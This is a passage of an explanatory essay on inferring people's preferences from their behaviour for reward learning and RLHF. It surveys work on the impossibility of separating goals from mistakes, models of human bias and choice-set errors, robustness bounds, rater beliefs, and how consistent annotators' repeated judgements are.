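They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Suppose the shortest program for Carl's policy is a million bits long. Any program that outputs a fitting planner and reward can also output the policy with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that because they add only a few lines to the policy. The greedy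 pair, for example, adds only "reward 1 if the action matches the policy" and "take the highest reward". All three degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible explanations.

A separate problem is that, for any planner and reward, the sign of the reward can be reversed without changing the policy if the planner reverses it back before acting. This makes the program only slightly longer. The explanation that Carl wants to quit smoking but gives in to cravings therefore fits his behaviour no better than one in which he wants to smoke as much as possible and his planner works against that goal.

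A small difference in length can still matter. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the two reversals took 20 bits, the twin would be about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann treat two programs as comparable if their lengths differ by less than some chosen constant, which hides this effect. But the shorter program may not be the correct one. "Find the lowest" takes no more code than "find the highest", so the result could depend on which reward happens to be shorter to write down.

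Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. One could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, since in each degenerate pair one of them is trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a new degenerate pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

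The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which a single symbol means "wants to quit, but gives in to cravings". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as running a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. Ordinary languages meet this condition. A language with human common sense about motives built in might meet it too, and would also make the friend's explanation short, but the answer would then come from the designer rather than from the preference for simplicity.

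### Whether the sensible explanation is really longer

Simplicity favours the wrong explanation only if the sensible one is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a full account of someone's biases contains a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify both the effect and how it varies between goods. They add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle involving gambles, their subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

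The sensible explanation is long, but Carl's policy is very long too. If his brain combines goals with a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for his behaviour might do the same, with 300,000 bits for the goals and 700,000 for the planner. The degenerate pairs have to contain the whole policy and a little more, so they would be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would correctly favour the sensible explanation.

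The best reply is that the sensible explanation contains information that the policy doesn't: how serious a mistake Carl is making in each situation. (The indifferent and greedy explanations put this at zero everywhere.) Similarly, a compressed file of two photographs will be noticeably bigger than a file of just the first, unless there is a simple way to work out the second photograph from the first. The dispute therefore depends on whether a short program could calculate Carl's mistakes from his behaviour. Nobody has found one, despite a long history of theories about rationality, which is some evidence that none exists but far from proof.

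Physics also explains events in two parts, laws and starting conditions, and these have degenerate versions too, such as an empty universe with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. But simple physical laws also predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Carl's policy already specifies what he would do in every situation, so dividing it into goals and mistakes adds no testable predictions. A forum post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, makes a related distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes people as attributing beliefs and desires to each other to predict behaviour, whereas the post is concerned with attributing preferences in order to satisfy them.

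### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of someone building an AI system. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers it wide open, even for a simulated person making simple decisions in a toy world.

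Machine learning normally judges a model by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of Carl would buy cigarettes when he does. To do better than a person by that person's own standards, a system needs a model of the person's errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair" rather than a detail to add later. More data about Carl would improve the predictions without showing which of his actions to discard.

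A system might get around this problem without modelling mistakes. It could give people more information and time to think, then extrapolate to what they would choose with unlimited amounts of both. The aim is to infer what they would endorse on reflection. This avoids listing Carl's errors, but someone still has to decide which conditions are good for thinking. Carl might reach different conclusions after a week without cigarettes than after a week of smoking.

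### What other evidence assumes

Carl could tell the learner that he wants to quit, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework this is just more behaviour, since his policy includes his answers to every question. The greedy explanation accounts for his statement by adding a reward for making it. A learner that treats his statement as true assumes that people's statements about their goals are mostly true. That is usually reasonable, but someone might say that she wants to help the poor, yet give little, and only when others are watching. She may care about the poor and be weak-willed, or she may want to look generous. The second explanation is simpler, but people who know her might not accept it.

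Looking inside the brain would provide evidence that no policy contains. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but someone who could read her decision procedure could tell them apart by seeing whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

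This only works if the reader knows which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, but the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Under one of Armstrong's forum posts, a commenter asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would be useless without a rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in it. Such a rule would need its own justification. Brain data could still narrow the options a great deal. For example, if it showed that Alice's decision never used information about her cards, the first explanation would be hard to defend.

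We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this is how we would find out in practice, but they say that it already relies on many assumptions. For example, we assume that she wants the same thing in both hands and that she isn't trying to lose when she makes an obviously winning move.

A more systematic version of this is to study people on tasks where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes training a model on behaviour with known rewards so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game. With the goal fixed, the researchers could infer what players believed about each serve, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs.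 Few people would object to that assumption about tennis, but applying the results to Carl would also require assuming that people go wrong about cigarettes in the same way as they do on tasks with known goals.

Cognitive science can also suggest which planners are likely. Suppose someone loses $1,000 by guessing wrongly whether the ten-thousandth digit of π is even. A learner that assumed perfect planning would conclude that she wanted to lose the money. It could avoid this mistake by accounting for people's inability to work out that digit in their heads. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a more formal prior, *rational inattention*, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. From choices in several environments, it derives a set of possible utilities, together with how much effort attention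 takes. It also gives a test of whether behaviour fits this model, so the data could refute it.

Passing the test would not settle whether a person has made a mistake. If Carl ignores the health warnings, the model can treat this as a sensible way to save effort, when he might call it self-deception. Some researchers go further and explain biases as good solutions for a mind with limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. Christiano similarly argues that the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising is probably "reproductive success", which isn't the answer anyone wants.

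People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, even though the impossibility result applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have derived from observation alone. A learner could adopt these assumptions, but it would also inherit people's disagreements about them. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

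Each of these methods therefore brings in a normative assumption, as the theorem implies it must. Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone would object to ruling out the anti-greedy planner, or to assuming that people can't calculate distant digits of π. But informed people disagree about whether a craving is a mistake or something Carl wants, and the answer determines whether an assistant should bring him cigarettes or hide them.

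Christiano accepts that simple models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Rawat and Rust report that researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers mostly want to arrive quickly and safely, and they choose roads fairly well. Christiano doubts that the same approach could work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have consequences far beyond any simple domain. Progress in cognitive science might eventually provide a better model of human error, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined".

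## Modelling systematic mistakes, and the cost of getting the model wrong

A learner can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes without assuming something about how people go wrong, but that assumption can be specific. For example, the learner might assume that people give too much weight to the present, then look for the preferences that would lead someone with that bias to behave as this person did. This can recover preferences that a model of purely random error would get backwards. But if the person has a different bias, the learner can end up with a less accurate estimate of their preferences than it had before seeing any behaviour.

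### Writing a bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tests this on a simulated diner choosing where to eat. The map has a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop, one near the diner's starting point and one beside the route to the café. In one episode, the diner heads for the café but turns into the second doughnut shop just before getting there. This makes little sense as a plan, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking.

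The walk does make sense for a person who discounts the future *hyperbolically*, which means dividing the value of a reward d minutes away by 1 + k·d. A larger k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1, and Ann values a doughnut at 10 and a café meal at 19. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 minutes away and the café is 7. The doughnut feels worth 10/5 = 2 and the meal 19/8 ≈ 2.4, so she sets off for the café. Four minutes later, she is 1 minute from the second doughnut shop and 3 from the café. The doughnut now feels worth 10/2 = 5 and the meal 19/4 = 4.75, so she stops for the doughnut.

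Evans and colleagues would call Ann *naive*, because she plans as if her later self will weigh the options as she does now. A *sophisticated* diner with the same preferences, Ben, would foresee the temptation and take a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop. Even though the café is 8 minutes away by that route, it feels worth 19/9 ≈ 2.1 to him, more than the nearest doughnut.

To infer preferences from such walks, Evans and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a diner. Its settings are what the diner values, what she believes about the restaurants, whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all, how impatient she is and how randomly she acts. The learner tries a grid of combinations and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that would often produce the observed walk. Ann's walk fits either a very erratic diner or a naive one who prefers the café.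 If she is naive, the distances above imply that the café is worth between 16 and 20 to her. Below 16, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 20, she would reach the café.

They then gave the learner three episodes in which the same diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route, and it assigned a 59% probability to the diner preferring the café. A model with only random error would favour doughnuts. Under Bradley–Terry, two choices out of three put doughnuts ahead by ln 2, or 0.69, and the long route to the café has to be treated as random error. More data of the same kind makes this worse. If a diner passes the shop every day and gives in nine times out of ten, the probability that the noise-only model assigns to her liking doughnuts best rises as the lunches accumulate. The model would make the same mistake about Carl, who may be trying to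 quit smoking.

When 50 people saw the same three episodes, 54% said that the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is compatible with an even split. It shows that people don't simply count choices, but not that they confidently recognise the diner's preference despite the temptation. Their explanations also depended on what they already knew about the diner. People who had already seen the diner favour the café rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the walk that ended in the second doughnut shop. Without that background, people more often wrote that the diner didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better, and the program also rated these explanations above temptation.

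Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program may only share the judges' "normative assumptions", as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, and those could be wrong. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. The diner in this experiment was invented, so nobody could check the verdicts against what she really wanted.

### Mistaken beliefs about the world

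The map also has a noodle shop, which is shut in one version. A diner who walks past it to the café may be avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was shut. A learner that assumes the diner knows everything rules out the second explanation.

Different combinations of beliefs and values can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose Ann will walk to the noodle shop whenever her estimated chance of getting a meal, multiplied by the meal's value to her, exceeds the effort. She behaves the same way whether she thinks there is a 50% chance that the shop is open and values noodles at 10, or thinks there is a 25% chance and values them at 20. The learner needs other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as whether she goes on a day when she can see the shop's lights on.

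Economists face this problem in *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of decisions that affect later decisions. Rawat and Rust describe its aim as inferring a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about the results of her actions from her choice probabilities. The standard method assumes that she chooses optimally given those beliefs, and that her choices look random only because she can see temporary influences on her preferences that the researcher can't.

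Inferring preferences lets researchers judge policies nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation from which to estimate the effect of a cut. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers inferred Danes' preferences about cars and simulated a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax. They found that this could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. The revenue claim depends only on predicting purchases accurately, but the claim that people would be better off also assumes that their purchases reflect what is good for them. If buyers underestimate fuel costs, the model would overstate how much they like cars that use a lot of fuel.

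### What raters believe about the AI

People's ratings of AI behaviour can depend on how capable they believe the AI is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two video clips, one of a car driving quickly along a cliff edge and the other of a car taking a longer inland road. A rater who trusts the car's driving may prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less well than she assumed, her preference will have taught it to take a road where it could go off the edge.

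In the usual model of RLHF, raters compare the rewards collected in each clip. Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters judge how good each action is given how they expect the AI to behave afterwards. Suppose a risky move leads to a position from which the AI can win or lose the same amount, while a safe move neither wins nor loses anything. The risky move is better only if the AI will go on to win more than half the time. Two raters who care equally about winning will therefore disagree if one expects a skilful AI and the other a clumsy one.

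When preferences are noiseless and compare single actions, the damage has a proven limit. If the rater's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate that would lead to the best possible training, the trained AI loses at most δ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is ten times δ. In simulations, training usually went best when raters' beliefs matched how often the AI actually acted at random. But when it did so 10% of the time, raters who thought it never did produced a better result than raters who knew the true rate.

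To see whether real raters are affected, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, a small effect). Neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video.

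Of the 259 people recruited, the final analysis kept 46 in each group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The crash video may also have made people care more about safety instead of changing their view of the car, although they did rate its skills lower in their written comments. Either way, a short video changed answers that a reward model would treat as evidence of a fixed preference. Developers could reduce the problem by telling raters about the AI's known limits, or by showing them how its latest version behaves.

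### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce an error that can occur even if the person chooses perfectly among the options she considers.

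At worst, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. In the earlier example, a robot is inferring how its owner feels about walking on a rug. The furniture leaves her two ways across the room, with 3 or 4 steps on the rug. She dislikes these steps, each of which gives her a utility of −1, so she takes the route with 3. The robot overlooks the furniture and assumes that she could have taken 0, 1 or 3 steps on the rug. If it started with equal probabilities that each step gives her a utility of −1 or +1, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, it now assigns a 96% probability to her enjoying the steps. With the correct options, it would have assigned a 73% probability to her disliking them.

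Freedman and colleagues measured such errors in simulated grids where the robot had to learn how its user felt about lava. They defined regret as how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set of options. Average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the best option was one that only the robot considered and the person also had options that the robot left out. It was only 0.23 when the robot's set included all of the person's options as well as the extra ones. The median was zero in both cases, and the high average came from a few large failures, the worst with a regret of nearly 25.

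Some of a robot's mistakes about which options a person had cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Freedman and colleagues prove that the robot's expected regret is then zero, because the loss from one mistake equals the gain from the reverse mistake.

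They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. In the rug example, adding the 4-step route to the robot's list lowers its confidence that the owner enjoys treading on the rug from 96% to 88%, but the robot still reaches the wrong conclusion. If a person makes a choice the robot had thought impossible, the robot can also treat this as a warning that its list is incomplete and act cautiously.

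### Learning the bias from data

Listing every bias by hand seems hopeless, so an alternative is to learn how people plan from examples. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A learner that can model only one bias, hyperbolic discounting, might instead conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

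They trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what a person would do from a map and a reward function. They could then hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward until the predictions matched a new person's behaviour. Because any reward fits any behaviour with a suitable planner, they had to add assumptions. The first was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The second was either that the learner knows the reward in some tasks, or that people plan nearly optimally. To build in near-optimal planning, they first trained the network to copy a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

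The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around small grids. Some were perfect, some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them were also noisy. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot would collect by acting on the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method correctly predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

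| How the learner models the planner | Reward, all 12 agents | Reward, perfect agent | Correct predictions, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learned, with neither | 3% | 3% | 72% |
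| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Learning the planner beat assuming one by 6 to 23 points on average. But the network planned imperfectly, so with the perfect agent it scored about 10 points lower than an exact algorithm. The exact algorithm also collected 96% to 99% with four of the five biased agents when they weren't noisy. These agents usually reached the best square, so their behaviour revealed which one it was. With the agent whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, the exact algorithm collected 9%.

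In the last two rows, the method that predicted behaviour best learned almost nothing about the reward, while the method that predicted worst inferred it almost perfectly. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy on new behaviour would have picked the one that was bad at inferring the reward. Many squares had several equally good moves, which lowers the prediction scores. A modern network would probably plan better than one from 2019, but it would still need the extra assumptions.

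### When a known bias helps

A person's systematic mistakes can reveal preferences that perfectly rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who may or may not like speed. If she is rational, she merges between two other cars either way, because that is the best plan in both cases. If she thinks only a few moments ahead, she merges when she doesn't care much about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake when she does.

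Chan and colleagues built each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning ahead. Under this rule, the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, if the person takes the best action. An optimist inflates the probabilities of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person discounts the future too heavily. A learner that knew the bias then tried to infer the reward. In the driving task, it began with four equally likely rewards. Observing a driver who planned seven steps ahead left its uncertainty almost unchanged, while observing one who planned three steps ahead reduced it to the equivalent of two equally likely rewards. In small random environments, all but one type of bias, at some strength, revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

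The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong bias. Suppose Ann looks only one street ahead, so she always eats at the near restaurant. The near restaurant is worth 1 to her, and the far one, which she never considers, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. A learner that models her short-sightedness gets no information about the far restaurant from her lunches, so it keeps both values at 50%. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 treats each lunch as evidence that the far restaurant is worth 0, and after five lunches it gives that a probability of 99.3%. If the far restaurant is worth 2, this learner would have done better to ignore her behaviour.

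Across their simulations, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did, and could be worse than making no inference at all. In many cases, though, a learner that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held even when the learner confused two kinds of short-sightedness: heavily discounting future rewards and planning only a limited number of steps ahead.

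All of this comes from simulated people, because researchers have no independent record of a real person's rewards to check an inference against. The result about the value of bias also assumes that the learner knows the bias precisely, which is the hard part. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they didn't test this.

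### How far a small error can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very wrong inferred reward, in which case improving the model would offer little protection. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence*, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as its probabilities move further from the right ones. When actions vary continuously, then for any dataset and any model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

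The proof adds a tiny quirk to the person's behaviour at exactly the point the learner observes. Suppose people set a dial between 0 and 1, and a hidden number θ determines whether they want it low (θ near 0) or high (θ near 1). The learner sees one person choose 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to stop within a trillionth of a turn of 0.9. This affects less than a thousandth of their choices, so the model still describes their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet anyone who knew about the quirk would take a choice of 0.9 as overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

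Real people are unlikely to have quirks that coincide so exactly with the data. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that rule them out, and prove that under those conditions

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over the datasets that the person might produce. The average on the right is over only the situations she encounters, and compares her behaviour with what the model predicts for her true reward. One condition is that unlimited data from a correct model would identify a single reward, which excludes the ambiguities of the previous section. The other is *strong log-concavity*: as the reward parameters vary, the log-probability of any action must have a single peak and curve downwards at a rate of at least c, both in the model and in the real person. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already made someone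 less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding can't make her more likely to choose vanilla.

Suppose Ann's true utility gap between two options is 0.62, so Bradley–Terry predicts that she picks the better one 65% of the time, but a bias raises this to 75%. The divergence is about 0.023. The learner infers a gap of 1.10, so its squared error is 0.23. With c = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the squared error is at most 0.46. But c depends on the range of rewards the learner considers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature is p(1−p), where p is the choice probability. If some candidate rewards make a choice 99% certain, c is at most 0.01 and the bound rises to at least 4.6, which is too loose to be useful.

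The guarantee also covers only the reward's parameters, not how well a robot will serve the person. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments, a small difference between two reward functions can lead to a large difference in results. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the model's divergence must fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position, which determined the reward. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of player models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank smoothly as the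 models got closer to the imitation.

This is encouraging, but the models improved along a straight path towards an answer the researchers already had. Someone building a model of a person from scratch could correct one error while introducing another. The reward was also a single number, far simpler than what people want from a chatbot. Hong and colleagues also simulated players who were still learning the game. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for some methods in this case and rules them out for others.

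### How accurate the model has to be

A model of a person is accurate enough when its errors don't change what the learner does for her. No single level of accuracy ensures this. A learner can misjudge how impatient Ann is and still send her to the café, but if its model leaves out temptation, it will send her for doughnuts however carefully it measures her choices. Leaving out one of her options or false beliefs can also lead to the wrong action. Including the right kinds of mistake in the model therefore matters more than measuring their strength, and a learner can check part of this by running the inference under several plausible models. If they all lead to the same action, the learner doesn't need to choose between them.

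When the reward functions that fit the feedback disagree, the learner can plan for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function consistent with the feedback and choose the answer whose worst possible error is smallest. In their example, a learner has six pieces of feedback and must estimate how much more someone would like one way of driving down a road than another. The rewards that fit the feedback put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The learner answers with the midpoint, 0.2, which is at most 0.82 from the truth. The true difference was 0.39. A learner that picked any one of the fitting rewards, as most methods do, could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

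This works only if the true reward is among those the learner keeps. If the learner treats one careless answer as a reliable comparison, it could exclude the true reward, and the guarantee would fail without warning. Lazzati and Metelli allow for some mistakes in demonstrations by keeping every reward under which the person's behaviour falls short of the best by at most a set amount, t. This requires a limit on how much reward the person's mistakes could lose, but not a model of what kind of mistakes they are.

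Suppose buying cigarettes is worth somewhere between −5 and 5 to Carl, walking past is worth 0, and he always buys. If t is 0, buying must be worth at least 0, so the learner estimates 2.5, give or take 2.5. If t is 2, the value could be as low as −2, and the estimate becomes 1.5, give or take 3.5. If t is 5, every value remains possible, so the learner learns nothing from his purchases. To choose t, someone has to judge how badly Carl might be serving his own interests, which can't be determined from any record of his purchases.

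## How consistent people's answers are when they are asked again

A learner can at least check whether people give the same answer twice. If Ann picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday, at least one of those answers misreports any fixed preference she has. Developers seldom run this check, because a repeated question costs as much as a new one. Measured consistency ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect. Much of that range comes from differences in what people judged, and some from researchers counting answers as repeats when they weren't.

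### The same comparison three days later

The cleanest recent test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The chatbot had facts about the participant's life when it wrote one answer but not the other. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

When asked again, the ten people preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences ought to be more stable, but with so few comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. One or two people who answered erratically could also have shifted all three figures.

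People were judging answers to their own questions about their own lives, which should make settled preferences more likely. But a language model had chosen pairs of answers that differed in their use of personal facts, and participants may not have cared much about some of those differences. The scale also included "about the same", so in some of the 24 cases where people did not repeat their earlier choice, they may have moved to a tie rather than switched sides.

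### Two explanations of the same 68%

Suppose every answer is either A or B. One explanation of the 68% is that Ann has a fixed preference in every comparison and reports it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Her two answers then match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 68%.

Another explanation is that Ann has a firm preference in 36% of the comparisons and never misreports it. In the other 64% she has no preference and picks at random. Her answers then match in all of the 36% and in half of the 64%, for a total of 68% again.

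Whether it helps to ask Ann more often depends on which explanation is right. If she makes errors, it helps, and the majority of five answers would be right 94% of the time. If she is flipping coins, nearly two-thirds of her answers are non-attitudes, and asking more often doesn't help with those because the majority of five random answers is also random.

Asking a third time wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that she gives the same answer all three times in 52% of comparisons. Any explanation must predict this if each pair of answers matches 68% of the time. Three answers are either unanimous, so all three pairs match, or split two to one, so exactly one pair matches. If u is the unanimous share, the share of matching pairs is u + (1 − u)/3, which equals 0.68 when u = 0.52.

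With four askings, the predictions finally differ.

| Ann's four answers | Fixed preference, 80% correct | 64% coin flips, 36% stable |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 24% |

The even splits are the most informative. About 150 comparisons, each asked four times, would usually be enough to distinguish 15% from 24%, but distinguishing 41% from 44% would take more than 2,000. These estimates assume that people don't just repeat answers they remember.

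Why people change their answers also matters for judging reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a model that correctly predicted 72.8% of "much better" judgements, while participants repeated such judgements 73.9% of the time. If people changed their answers because they were choosing at random on some comparisons, no model could predict more than 73.9%, and this one could improve by only about 1 point. If people instead have a fixed preference and sometimes misreport it, they report it correctly about 85% of the time, and a better model could gain about 12 points.

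Political scientists have argued over these two explanations for decades. In 1964, Philip Converse analysed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many answers correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been lower over the longer gap. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random, giving what he later called "non-attitudes". In 1975, Christopher Achen replied that most people did have stable attitudes, but vague survey questions measured them badly.

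Both had three rounds of interviews to work with. For yes-or-no answers, as the calculation shows, three rounds could never have settled the matter. (The survey offered more than two answers, which helps a little.)

Checks like these are cheap to add to an annotation project. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who answers every item at random. But a 68% agreement rate measured on 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

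### People who vary their answers on purpose

A third possibility is that Ann changes her answer deliberately. In an experiment published in 2017, the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same gambles several times in a row, and told them in advance that the questions would repeat. Most people still switched at least once when neither gamble was clearly better, but they rarely switched when one was. They could hardly have forgotten their previous answer or learned anything new in between. Some paid a small sum to have a coin decide for them.

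Suppose one person prefers A but answers wrongly 20% of the time, and another deliberately picks A four times out of five. Both will match their earlier answers 68% of the time, and no number of repeats would distinguish them. But the second person makes no mistakes. She wants a mixture, and a learner that changed all her answers to A would be overriding that preference.

It's unclear how often annotators deliberately vary their answers when a question is repeated. People choosing between gambles may like to vary their choices because they don't know which one will determine their payment. An annotator paid a fixed fee to compare two chatbot answers has less reason to, but she might still do it when she can't decide and feels that always picking the same answer would overstate her view.

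### Inconsistent ratings in AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues took their contradictory ratings from two existing datasets: PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies on a slider, and PluriHarms, which supplied the ratings of harmful requests. They searched both datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

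| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

They conclude that typical raters, not just a few careless ones, are routinely inconsistent. If these figures hold up, they apply widely, but several don't mean what they appear to.

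One problem is the 15-point cut-off, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in a person's scores. If these differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation, however noisy the scores are. A rate near one-third is therefore weak evidence of how consistent people are, unless 15 points matters for some other reason, such as changing which of two answers a reward model learns to prefer.

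The figures in the PRISM column are also inconsistent with each other. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by 14 points or less, the remaining fifth would have to differ by at least 63 points on average to bring the overall average to 23.7, yet the 44 exact repeats among them differ by only 35. The median rater's inconsistency rate of 56.4% is also hard to reconcile with the pooled rate of 19.9%, because the more consistent raters would have to have supplied most of the pairs. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity cut-off but lists 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The average difference and the median rate would both fit that larger pool much better.

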